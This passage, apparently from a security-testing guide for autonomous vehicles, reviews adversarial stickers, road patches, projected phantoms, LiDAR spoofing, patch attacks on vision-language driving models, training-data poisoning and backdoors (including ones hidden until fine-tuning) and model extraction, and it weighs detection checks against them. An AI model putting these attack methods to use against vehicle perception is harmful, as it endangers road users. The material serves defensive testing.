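can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Intuitively, a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much.

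If σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a traffic sign crop get the same class, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. For a crop of 64 × 64 pixels, this R covers every attack that changes each value by at most 1.4 brightness levels, much less than the usual limit of 8. For a two-megapixel Cityscapes image, the same R covers only changes of up to 0.06 levels per value.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the original network. A vehicle that processes 30 frames per second would have to run the network 30,000 times per second to obtain this guarantee. The network also has to recognise signs through noise of 64 brightness levels, which lowers its accuracy.

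Patch certificates cover an attacker who can change one small area of the image in any way. One method classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and counts the votes. For example, an image 64 pixels wide gives 64 votes if a strip 8 pixels wide starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 6 pixels wide touches at most 6 + 8 − 1 = 13 strips. If 45 strips vote for "stop sign" and 12 for the runner-up, the worst patch could change the result to 32 against 25, and "stop sign" would still win. If the votes were 38 against 20, the patch could reverse the outcome.

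This certificate holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the whole system, but not for two patches or a larger one. In a full camera image, a sticker that is 6 pixels wide at 40 m is 12 pixels wide at 20 m, so the certificate can stop holding as the car approaches. Each strip also shows only an eighth of the sign, which makes mistakes more likely on clean images.

Both kinds of certificate guarantee only that the output stays the same, so a network that always outputs "stop sign" would pass on every image. Testers should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds.

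### Are pixel-level attackers realistic?

An attacker with enough access to add computed noise to the camera data could also replace the whole image or send false commands to the brakes. Such an attacker would have little reason to keep the changes small, because nobody watches the camera stream while the vehicle is driving. On this view, the attack that causes near-total failure at 8/255 poses hardly any danger in practice.

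The usual defence of white-box attacks, which *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also gives, is that they stand in for the worst case. The small perturbation budget ensures that the correct label stays the same, so any change in the output is an error. Halmosi and colleagues add that vulnerability to such tiny changes is a sign of fundamental flaws in the features a network has learned.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the worst case depends on which changes the test allows. A sticker covers only a small part of the image, but it can turn a white area black, which is far outside a budget of 8 levels (8/255). A network could therefore withstand every attack within that budget and still fail because of a sticker. Failing the pixel test also does not show that a network is unsafe in ordinary noise, since random changes of the same size have a much smaller effect.

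Pixel attacks are more useful as a development tool. They are repeatable and need few resources and no printed objects, so a developer can use them to compare versions of a network or to check whether a new defence merely hides the gradient. If the threat analysis finds that someone could access the image data, encrypting and authenticating the camera link is probably a better remedy than adversarial training, since it also stops an attacker from replacing the whole image.

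## Testing attacks on signs, roads and sensors

An attacker without access to the camera data can still change what the sensors record. Stickers on a sign, patches on the road, projected images and lasers aimed at the LiDAR all work from outside the vehicle. These attacks are harder to carry out than pixel attacks because the attacker prepares one object in advance, and the vehicle records it from many positions in uncontrolled light. They are also harder to test because a wrong output in some camera frames doesn't always lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

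### What a physical attack must survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons why a pattern that works on a computer can fail on the street. The camera's distance and angle change as the vehicle approaches, and the light changes with the weather and time of day. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. Printers reproduce colours only approximately, and the camera may not record very faint changes.

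Attackers therefore compute a pattern that works on average over many random variations, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT):

minimise over δ: average over t of L(f(t(x + M × δ)), y*)

The symbols x, δ, f and L have the same meaning as in the formula for evasion attacks. M is a mask that is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. Each t is a random combination of size, angle and brightness, and y* is the class the attacker wants. Roughly speaking, if near and far views are equally common, a pattern that works in 70% of each scores better in the search than one that works in 99% of near views and no far ones.

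An attack is prepared only for the variations included in its search. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) drew new variations at every step, so 3,000 steps with 32 variations each cover 96,000 views. Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs, because computed variations can miss physical effects. A test report should state the ranges of the variations. If an attack computed for bright daylight fails at dusk, this is weak evidence that the network is robust at dusk.

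### The test ladder

Testers usually begin with digital patches, which cost little, and take fewer attacks to each later stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital patch in recorded images | Whether the network has the weakness, over thousands of images | Whether the pattern survives printing, light and the camera |
| Simulation with the driving software | How tracking, planning and braking respond, including collisions | Whether simulated light, materials and sensors match real ones |
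| Printed object on a closed track | Whether the pattern works through a real camera | How the vehicle would react, if the test only analyses the video |
| Complete vehicle | Whether the car displays, brakes or steers wrongly | Which component failed, and how other models or software versions behave |

At each stage, the tester needs two controls: the unaltered object, and the same object with a random pattern the same size as the attack pattern. The second control is needed because any large sticker can cause errors by hiding part of a sign. On a track, the tester should count approaches instead of frames. If an attack fails in all 29 of 29 independent approaches, its success rate under those conditions is below 10% with 95% confidence.

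### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 12 m away. They then drove towards it from about 76 m at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and classified every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, the success rates were 80% for photographs and 87.5% for video frames.

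The test conditions favoured the attacker. The team had trained both classifiers itself, knew their weights, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With partly random crops, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A car has to find the sign in the whole image first, and in the same year *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that common object detectors still recognised the altered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that the two sides responded to each other several times within months. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to detectors.

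### From missed frames to missed signs

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in 60% of frames. If the vehicle's approach to the sign spans 20 frames and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of them is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. But errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. In the extreme case, the detector misses the sign in every frame on 60% of approaches and in no frame on the others. The frame-level rate is still 60%, and so is the chance of missing the sign completely. Because the same frame-level rate can lead to such different results for the vehicle, testers have to measure whole approaches.

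In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how five combinations of attack and detector affect a complete driving system. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found them. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in up to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

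The 71.2% is itself misleading, as the miss rates for that detector, YOLOv2, show:

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| Five ranges beyond 20 m | 100% | 99.9–100% |

The detector never finds a clean sign beyond 20 m, yet every miss there counts as a success for the attack. With the same averaging, the detector misses the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack adds only about five percentage points. Eykholt and colleagues avoid this error by counting an attack as successful only where the network recognises the clean sign.

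The distance at which the detector misses a sign also matters. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) needs about 15 m to brake, so it must detect the sign from at least that far away. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still had a detection rate of 90.4% between 15 and 20 m, which was enough for the tracker to keep the sign in memory.

When Wang and colleagues optimised the attacks for the distances that matter for braking, the share of runs with a violation rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, it rose from 0 to 100%, while the detector's overall miss rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. Violations also depended on the tracker and braking settings. With a tracker that forgets a sign after five consecutive missed frames, even the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph under gentle braking, but in none under hard braking.

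The original attacks may be more dangerous than they appear in the simulation, because the simulation dropped detections independently at random. At a detection rate of 90%, the probability of five independent misses in a row is 0.00001. In real video, misses cluster, so long gaps are more common. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would preserve these clusters. Reporting the longest run of missed frames before the braking point would also let an engineer compare it with the tracker's memory.

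Missed pedestrians were more serious than missed signs in the same study. A printed T-shirt from earlier research led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the improved version raised this to 82%.

### Road patches and projected images

A lane-keeping system limits how fast the steering can turn, so a single wrong frame has little effect. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that one fooled frame moves a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) sideways by at most 0.3 mm, while leaving a highway lane takes 0.735 m. An attack therefore has to work in many consecutive frames, and each wrong steering movement changes the camera's next view.

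The attack used patterns that look like dirt on a road repair, computed to account for the car's movement. In 80 scenarios from real driving recordings, it steered a car running the open-source system openpilot out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. This took 0.9 seconds on average, or about 18 camera frames. Drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so a person supervising the system would usually be too late.

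The team injected attack traces into a real car's system instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, although its automatic emergency braking was on. This test measures what happens after lane detection goes wrong, but not how reliably a printed patch would cause the error. The attack also requires full knowledge of the system.

Projected images need no such knowledge. Nassi and colleagues (2020) introduced "phantom" attacks, which show a car an image of an object that is not there. According to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Nassi's team misled a Tesla Model S at night with fake lane lines projected from a drone. Gupta and Passerone describe a variant in which electronic displays show false pedestrians or speed limits, causing vehicles to brake suddenly or drive too fast.

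A phantom differs from an adversarial example because the image shows a pedestrian and the network interprets it correctly. Adversarial training is therefore the wrong remedy. The vehicle has to check whether the object has depth. The test should record the shortest time a phantom can appear and still cause a reaction.

### Traffic sign recognition in production cars

Manufacturers rarely publish how their recognition systems work, so outsiders have to rely on attacks computed on substitute networks. Morgulis and colleagues at the car electronics supplier Harman used this method in 2019 to make printed speed limit signs. They report that the signs consistently fooled a real car's commercial recognition system in drive-by tests. The result covers only one car, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

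*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognise stop signs, three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, and one of them recognises both. The study used three published attacks that hide a sign from the network with stickers: RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the later SIB and FTE. Each attack was computed on two networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

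The team drove each car past the signs three times per combination, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons with similar light. They counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. Both successes were with stop signs and on the same car, the one that recognises both kinds of sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.7% of the tests, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred between academic networks.

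The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its original paper reported success against a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this test. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. A tester who tried only the best attack from the digital stage on the car would have missed both weaknesses.

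Three runs per combination are enough to find a weakness but not to measure it. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the outcomes, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

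### How a car's memory changes the success rate

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. They had apparently stored its position until they passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically deletes an object within three seconds after it disappears from view.

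This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Suppose the approach consists of m time windows, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in window i with probability f_i:

hidden sign = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

false sign = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five windows, a hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches and a false sign on 97%. Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed stop signs filmed at distances of up to 30 m, averaging over several driving speeds and storage times:

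| Hiding attack | Frames with hidden sign | Estimated approaches with hidden sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, weights known | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, weights known | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, weights known | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, transferred to six other networks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Counting success per approach instead of per frame changes which of SIB's attacks is more successful. When the attacker knows the weights, the hiding attack is about three times as successful as the false-sign attack per frame, but the false sign succeeds in 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1%. After transfer to other networks, the false sign succeeds in 64.2% of approaches and the hiding attack in 12.4%. A manufacturer that tests only for hidden signs would therefore miss the attack that succeeds in more approaches. The commercial test did not include false signs, so it is still unknown how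 well they work on the four cars.

The formulas treat the windows as independent, but windows can be correlated, just as frames can. If success depends mainly on the light that day, an attack works in all five windows or in none. Hiding attacks and false signs then both succeed on about half of the approaches, instead of 3% and 97% respectively. The table's estimates are therefore probably too low for hiding attacks and too high for false signs.

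Memory doesn't fully explain the results from the four cars either, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the one vulnerable car has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the academic ones may matter more, but outsiders can't inspect the cars' networks.

The low test speed may also have contributed, because the car park had a limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 m away and needs one second to store it. Suppose also that an attack has a 90% probability of hiding the sign in each second. At 30 mph, the approach lasts 2.2 seconds and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. At 5 mph, the approach lasts 13.4 seconds and it succeeds only 24% of the time. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal driving speed, so a track test should include the speeds at which cars pass the sign.

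### LiDAR spoofing on older and newer sensors

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker can create false points or remove real ones by sending their own pulses. Until recently, nearly all tests of these attacks used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine sensors, old and new.

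Creating a false object of a chosen shape requires precise timing. On the VLP-16, the team placed more than 6,000 false points in chosen patterns, such as a car or a person, compared with about 200 in earlier work. The VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which they could control the points this precisely. Many newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which prevents attacks that depend on synchronisation.

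These features do not stop an attack that floods the sensor with rapid pulses, because such an attack needs no synchronisation. It can remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 × 10 m, enough to hide five cars. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that existing countermeasures do not prevent missed pedestrians. A carmaker therefore has to test for false objects and missing objects separately, on the sensor it installs.

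Manipulating LiDAR points is only the first step of an attack. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that false points placed without regard to the detection software do not produce a false obstacle. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps from a missed object to a planning error and a collision. For object removal, it lists several conditions: the attack has to continue without much interruption, the target has to be close, and the vehicle has to rely mainly on LiDAR when it combines its sensors. A tester can check each condition separately to find where the vehicle stops the attack.

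The attacker also has to hit a moving sensor. *WIP* (2024), a workshop paper on attacks at cruising speed, calls aiming from the roadside a significant technical challenge. Attack results from a stationary vehicle are therefore an upper limit for the same equipment used against a moving one.

### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested a black-box attack on three such systems in the CARLA simulator. The attack used posters with computed patterns, placed on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a highway.

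With the posters, the models recommended the dangerous action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the posters, they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3%.

The failures also persisted across frames. The team analysed one frame every half second, and the longest run of wrong recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds. If frames failed independently at a rate of 75%, the longest run in ten frames would average about five, so these failures cluster. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not help.

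The LeapVAD model's output still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so at least 16.6% of them had both. A test that checks only detection would count those frames as correct, even though the recommendation was unsafe.

The results may not carry over to printed posters. The search randomly varied brightness by only 10% in either direction, far less than the difference between sun and shade. The study also measures recommendations, not collisions. A track test should include an ordinary advertisement in the same place, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of any large poster.

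Other studies let the attack influence the driving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker drives ahead of the victim's car and displays patches that steer the victim's car towards a destination the attacker chooses. This worked on 34 of 39 pairs of routes in simulation. In *AD²* (2026), altering only some of the frames was enough to significantly degrade the driving of systems that turn images directly into driving commands. Memory's protection against hidden signs therefore does not extend to every kind of driving system.

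### What tracking and sensor fusion prevent

Tracking helps against brief misses, but it also preserves false detections. Combining sensors (fusion) involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an attack on the camera succeeds on 30% of approaches and a separate attack on the LiDAR succeeds on 20%. Assume also that the two succeed independently, and that each rate is the same whether the attacker hides a real object or creates a false one.

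| The vehicle brakes if | Real object hidden | False object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an object | 6% | 44% |
| Both sensors report an object | 44% | 6% |

No fixed rule is best against both attacks. Braking when either sensor reports an object protects pedestrians but lets an attacker cause needless emergency stops. A vehicle can combine the rules, for instance by slowing gently for an object that only one sensor reports.

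Fusion works best when an attack leaves the second sensor unaffected. A projected pedestrian has no depth, so the LiDAR measures only the road or wall it is projected onto. LiDAR helps less with a stop sign, because it can detect the plate but hardly what is printed on it. A map with stored signs could provide this information, but the four production cars could not have used one in the test, since no map contains temporary signs on a car park roof.

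Attackers can also target two types of sensor at once. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that hide people from both visible-light and infrared detectors. They also describe the frustum attack, which places false LiDAR points where they agree with the camera image. Researchers tested this attack on three types of camera-LiDAR fusion. In their 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues therefore expect cross-checking between sensors to make attacks harder but not to be a fundamental defence.

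A cross-check is more reliable when the attacker cannot influence the second source. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks the software that determines a vehicle's position from LiDAR data. Its defence compares this position with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser does not affect. The paper reports that this accurately detects the attack and reduces the position error.

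### How serious is the threat?

Sceptics can argue that physical attacks on perception are mostly a laboratory problem. They can point to the 28 failed combinations, the difficulty of aiming a laser at a moving car, and the detailed knowledge that many attacks require. They can also note that a vandal could make a car miss a stop sign by simply covering it.

This argument is strongest for hidden signs. The next driver or road worker can easily see that a sign is covered, but some attacks leave nothing for people to notice. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that become active only in a car's headlights at night, and flickering light that appears as stripes in the camera image but is invisible to the eye. False signs and phantoms also need to fool a car only briefly. And a weakness in one car is likely to exist in every car of that model with the same software, so a low average across brands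 does little to reduce the risk for owners of the vulnerable model.

Both sides rely mostly on incomplete tests. Tests on complete vehicles cover few models, speeds and weather conditions, while simulations cover many situations but their results depend on how realistic the simulation is. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next. Manufacturers have to assess risks for each vehicle type under UN Regulation No. 155, so testing their own cars this way matters more to them than the average result across other companies' cars.

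## Testing for manipulated training data and copied or altered models

Attackers can use stickers and projected images to fool a finished network. An attacker with access to the training data or the weights can also make the network fail whenever a chosen signal appears. BSI illustrates this with traffic signs. The attacker adds mislabeled training images of signs with a yellow sticky note on them. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads any sign with such a note.

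In this poisoning attack, the planted behaviour is a backdoor, and the note is its trigger.

### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

An ordinary test set contains almost no triggers. If 3 of 10,000 test signs have a yellow note and the network misreads all three, its accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. The result can be even more misleading if a carmaker buys a poisoned dataset and splits it into training and test data. The poisoned test images then have the attacker's labels, so the network's wrong answers count as correct. Test data should therefore come from a different supplier and different annotators, as well as from different scenes.

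A backdoor test reports two numbers. Clean performance is the usual score on images without the trigger. The attack success rate is

attack success rate = triggered images with the output the attacker wants / all triggered images

This rate can look high without any backdoor, because some images already belong to the attacker's target class. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a stricter rate, which leaves out images of the target class and counts only predictions that the trigger changes. In a test with two classes, one older attack had a success rate of 57.0% by the usual count and 1.9% by the stricter one.

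Measuring either rate requires a known trigger. For a network from a supplier, a tester can measure clean performance but not the success rate of an unknown backdoor. Published success rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

### Two traffic cones as a trigger

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one fallen, close together beside the lane boundary. They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images of the TuSimple lane dataset and redrew the boundary in a wrong direction. They then measured the angle between the correct and the predicted direction of travel on 50 images with cones and 50 without:

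| Network | Backdoored, no cones | Not backdoored, cones | 20 poisoned images, cones | 100 poisoned images, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.6° | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.5° | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

The first column of results shows the clean performance, and the second is a control showing that cones alone hardly disturb these networks. At an error of 23°, a vehicle is about 4 m off course after 10 m, more than the width of a lane. Han and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.6% of the data, works almost as well as poisoning 100, so an annotator who handles a small part of the dataset could plant the backdoor.

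The team also placed real cones in front of two unmanned vehicles. One vehicle turned left on a right-hand bend and hit trees. These drives demonstrate that the attack can work on a road, but the team did not measure how often it succeeds there.

### Backdoors in object detectors

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, planted a backdoor that makes traffic signs disappear from a detector's output if they have a blue square on them. They trained with digitally added squares and tested with both digital squares and photographs of real ones:

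| Detector | mAP without backdoor | mAP with backdoor | Success, digital square | Success, real square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 | 56.4 | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 54.0 | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 59.3 | 53.2 | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 57.2 | 93% | 66% |

The backdoor lowers clean mAP by 1 to 6 points. A developer who also trained a clean version might notice the larger losses, but a carmaker who buys the finished detector has no clean version to compare it with.

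This attacker is stronger than the one with the cones because they control the training itself. They poison half of the images and add a penalty whenever the detector recognises an object with the trigger. Poisoning the data alone gave erratic results. One such method hid 94% of the digitally marked signs from DINO (a detector unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone) but only 4% from Faster R-CNN. For detectors, outsourced training and purchased weights therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the annotations.

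If the attacker wants the detector to report the wrong class rather than miss the object, the success rate can overstate the damage. On everyday photographs, an older attack made FCOS report the attacker's class for 99% of triggered objects, but FCOS still reported the correct class for 76% of them. Dunnett and colleagues call the second figure the true detection rate. A test needs both rates because a vehicle that receives two boxes for one sign may still act on the right one.

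Other recent attacks use less conspicuous triggers or different parts of the driving software:

- Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to paint triggers that blend into the road scene. Their attacker needs the training data and knowledge of the network.
- *MOBA* (2025) presents a trigger for LiDAR detectors based on how strongly a material reflects laser light. It makes boxes shrink or disappear.
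- *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90% against a driving model that uses language, with 2.5% of the data poisoned and no false activations.
- *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a network that predicts how a scene will develop. In one example, an oncoming delivery rider vanishes from the prediction, and the unchanged planning software continues towards the rider. Testing the planner alone would not reveal the cause.

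### Backdoors in pretrained backbones

A carmaker who builds on a downloaded backbone also inherits any backdoor in it. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists two ways to plant one: poisoning the unlabelled images used for pretraining, or changing the weights directly. Jin and colleagues take the second route and hide the result in three steps:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the backbone on data similar to the victim's, and compute a trigger that works on all of them.
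2. Train the backbone on the task and the backdoor together.
3. Train it again to suppress the backdoor, then publish it.

The backdoor is reactivated when the user fine-tunes the model on clean data, so a tester who examines only the downloaded backbone would miss it. With a ResNet-50 and satellite images, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 0.01% to 87%, with a clean accuracy of 93%. With DINOv2, the stricter success rate after fine-tuning was about 40% on two tasks whose final test data came from a different source than the attacker's data.

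All of these experiments tested classifiers, and none used driving data. The attacker also has to anticipate the user's task. When the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead of photographed house numbers, the stricter rate fell from 45% to almost zero. This limit offers carmakers little protection, because an attacker can easily guess that they will train a backbone to recognise pedestrians and traffic signs.

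### Four checks and what they assume

| Check | Assumption about the attacker | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance of data and weights | Is not a trusted supplier or employee | A trusted annotator mislabels 20 images |
| Search for anomalous training samples | Leaves visible traces in data the tester has | The trigger appears only after the software shrinks the image |
| Trigger reconstruction | Uses one small, fixed trigger for one class | The network has no classes, or the trigger covers the whole image |
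| Fine-tuning or pruning | Has kept the backdoor separate from useful features | The backdoor returns after more training |

**Provenance.** The carmaker records the source and cryptographic hash of each dataset and weight file, and who labelled the data. The hash is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation from the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz recommends verifying suppliers and keeping a bill of materials for AI components. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but that file may already have been poisoned. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all external data and models fully.

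**Anomalous samples.** If 20 of 3,626 images are poisoned, an inspector has to view about 500 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the inspector recognises only half of the poisoned images, the number rises to about 1,000. A tester can also train a network on data from other suppliers and inspect the images where its output disagrees with the label.

Both searches can miss the second attack by Han and colleagues. They altered images so slightly that the road looks normal and the label looks correct. When the training software shrinks the image, a different road with two cones appears, and the label is now wrong. The resulting backdoors caused errors of 21° to 35°. Inspectors should therefore view images at the size the network receives. According to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), the original pretraining data for a third-party backbone is frequently unavailable, which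 makes the search impossible.

**Trigger reconstruction.** For each class y_t, an algorithm looks for the smallest patch that turns many different images into that class:

minimise over m and p: average L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), y_t) + λ × Σ m

Here m is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets where the patch goes, p is its pattern, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If most classes need a patch of about 400 pixels but "speed limit 100" needs only 20, that class is suspicious.

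This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. In two rounds with object detectors, it achieved AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93, where AUC is the probability that the scanner rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. But when backdoors are rare, most of the networks it flags can still be clean. For example, a scanner with an AUC of 0.96 might flag 88% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones. If one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the flagged networks are backdoored. Reese and colleagues also found that clean networks can have "natural" trojans, which are learned shortcuts that resemble planted triggers and cause false alarms.

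The method performs worse outside the conditions it was built for. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version, cannot test lane networks because they have no classes. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) notes that someone testing a pretrained backbone often doesn't know the target class or the later task. Against the hidden backdoors of Jin and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged none of five backbones before fine-tuning and one of five afterwards, for the wrong class. DECREE, a version for backbones, flagged none of the ten. A newer method, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five backdoored CLIP networks and reduced the attack success rate to 2%, but it works only for CLIP. With five networks per test, even a perfect result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 55%.

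**Fine-tuning and pruning.** Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Jin and colleagues tried this on their fine-tuned ResNet-50:

| State of the network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored and fine-tuned | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| After pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| After more training on clean data | 92.4% | 47.6% |

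Pruning weakened the backdoor, but the training needed to restore accuracy also restored much of it, so a tester who stopped after pruning would have overestimated the benefit. When Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their sign detectors on clean images, the success rate of the disappearance attack stayed above 40% in most cases. However, they used only 50 or 100 images, and a carmaker could use many thousands.

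TrojAI also tested a separate network that corrects suspicious activations. It reduced the attack success rate to 7%, while clean networks kept 98% accuracy. With simple pruning, the attack success rate was 24% and clean networks kept 51% accuracy. But the correcting network was trained on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a carmaker would have to build such a collection first. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

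Each check can fail, so a carmaker should measure how often its own checks find backdoors. One team plants different triggers in copies of the training data, and another team runs the checks without knowing which copies are poisoned. If the second team finds 8 of 10 backdoors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 44% to 97%. This estimate applies only to triggers like the planted ones.

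### Copying a network through queries

An attacker who cannot get a network's weights may still be able to train a substitute by sending unlabelled road images to the network and using its outputs as labels. White-box attacks computed on the substitute may also work on the original. Most attacks computed on academic networks failed against the four production cars, but a substitute trained on a car's own outputs might imitate that car's network more closely.

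In *MEAOD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) copied detectors trained on the driving dataset nuImages by querying them with road images from BDD100K and pictures from the internet. With 10,000 queries, the copies reached 70% to 85% of the originals' mAP50. They did not need to know the originals' architecture. For one detector, choosing the images at random gave 70%, compared with 80% for the full method. With up to 25,000 queries, performance levelled off at about 86%.

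A substitute can perform well without making the same mistakes as the original. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) therefore distinguish accuracy, which compares the substitute's outputs with the correct labels, from fidelity, which compares them with the original's outputs. If both networks are 90% accurate, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of images. In their experiments with small photographs, substitutes copied the original's correct outputs much better than its wrong ones.

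To estimate how many queries an attacker needs, the tester runs the theft:

1. Give the substitute only the outputs an attacker could see, such as the sign shown on the dashboard or full boxes with confidences.
2. Train substitutes with increasing budgets, for example 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 queries.
3. For each budget, measure accuracy, fidelity and how often attacks computed on the substitute also fool the original.
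4. Report the smallest budget at which these attacks reach the success rate that the threat analysis treats as harmful.

The result is an upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs, because a better method might need fewer. Testers also have to convert this number into time. At one useful frame per second, a car's owner could collect 10,000 answers in under three hours if the outputs are accessible.

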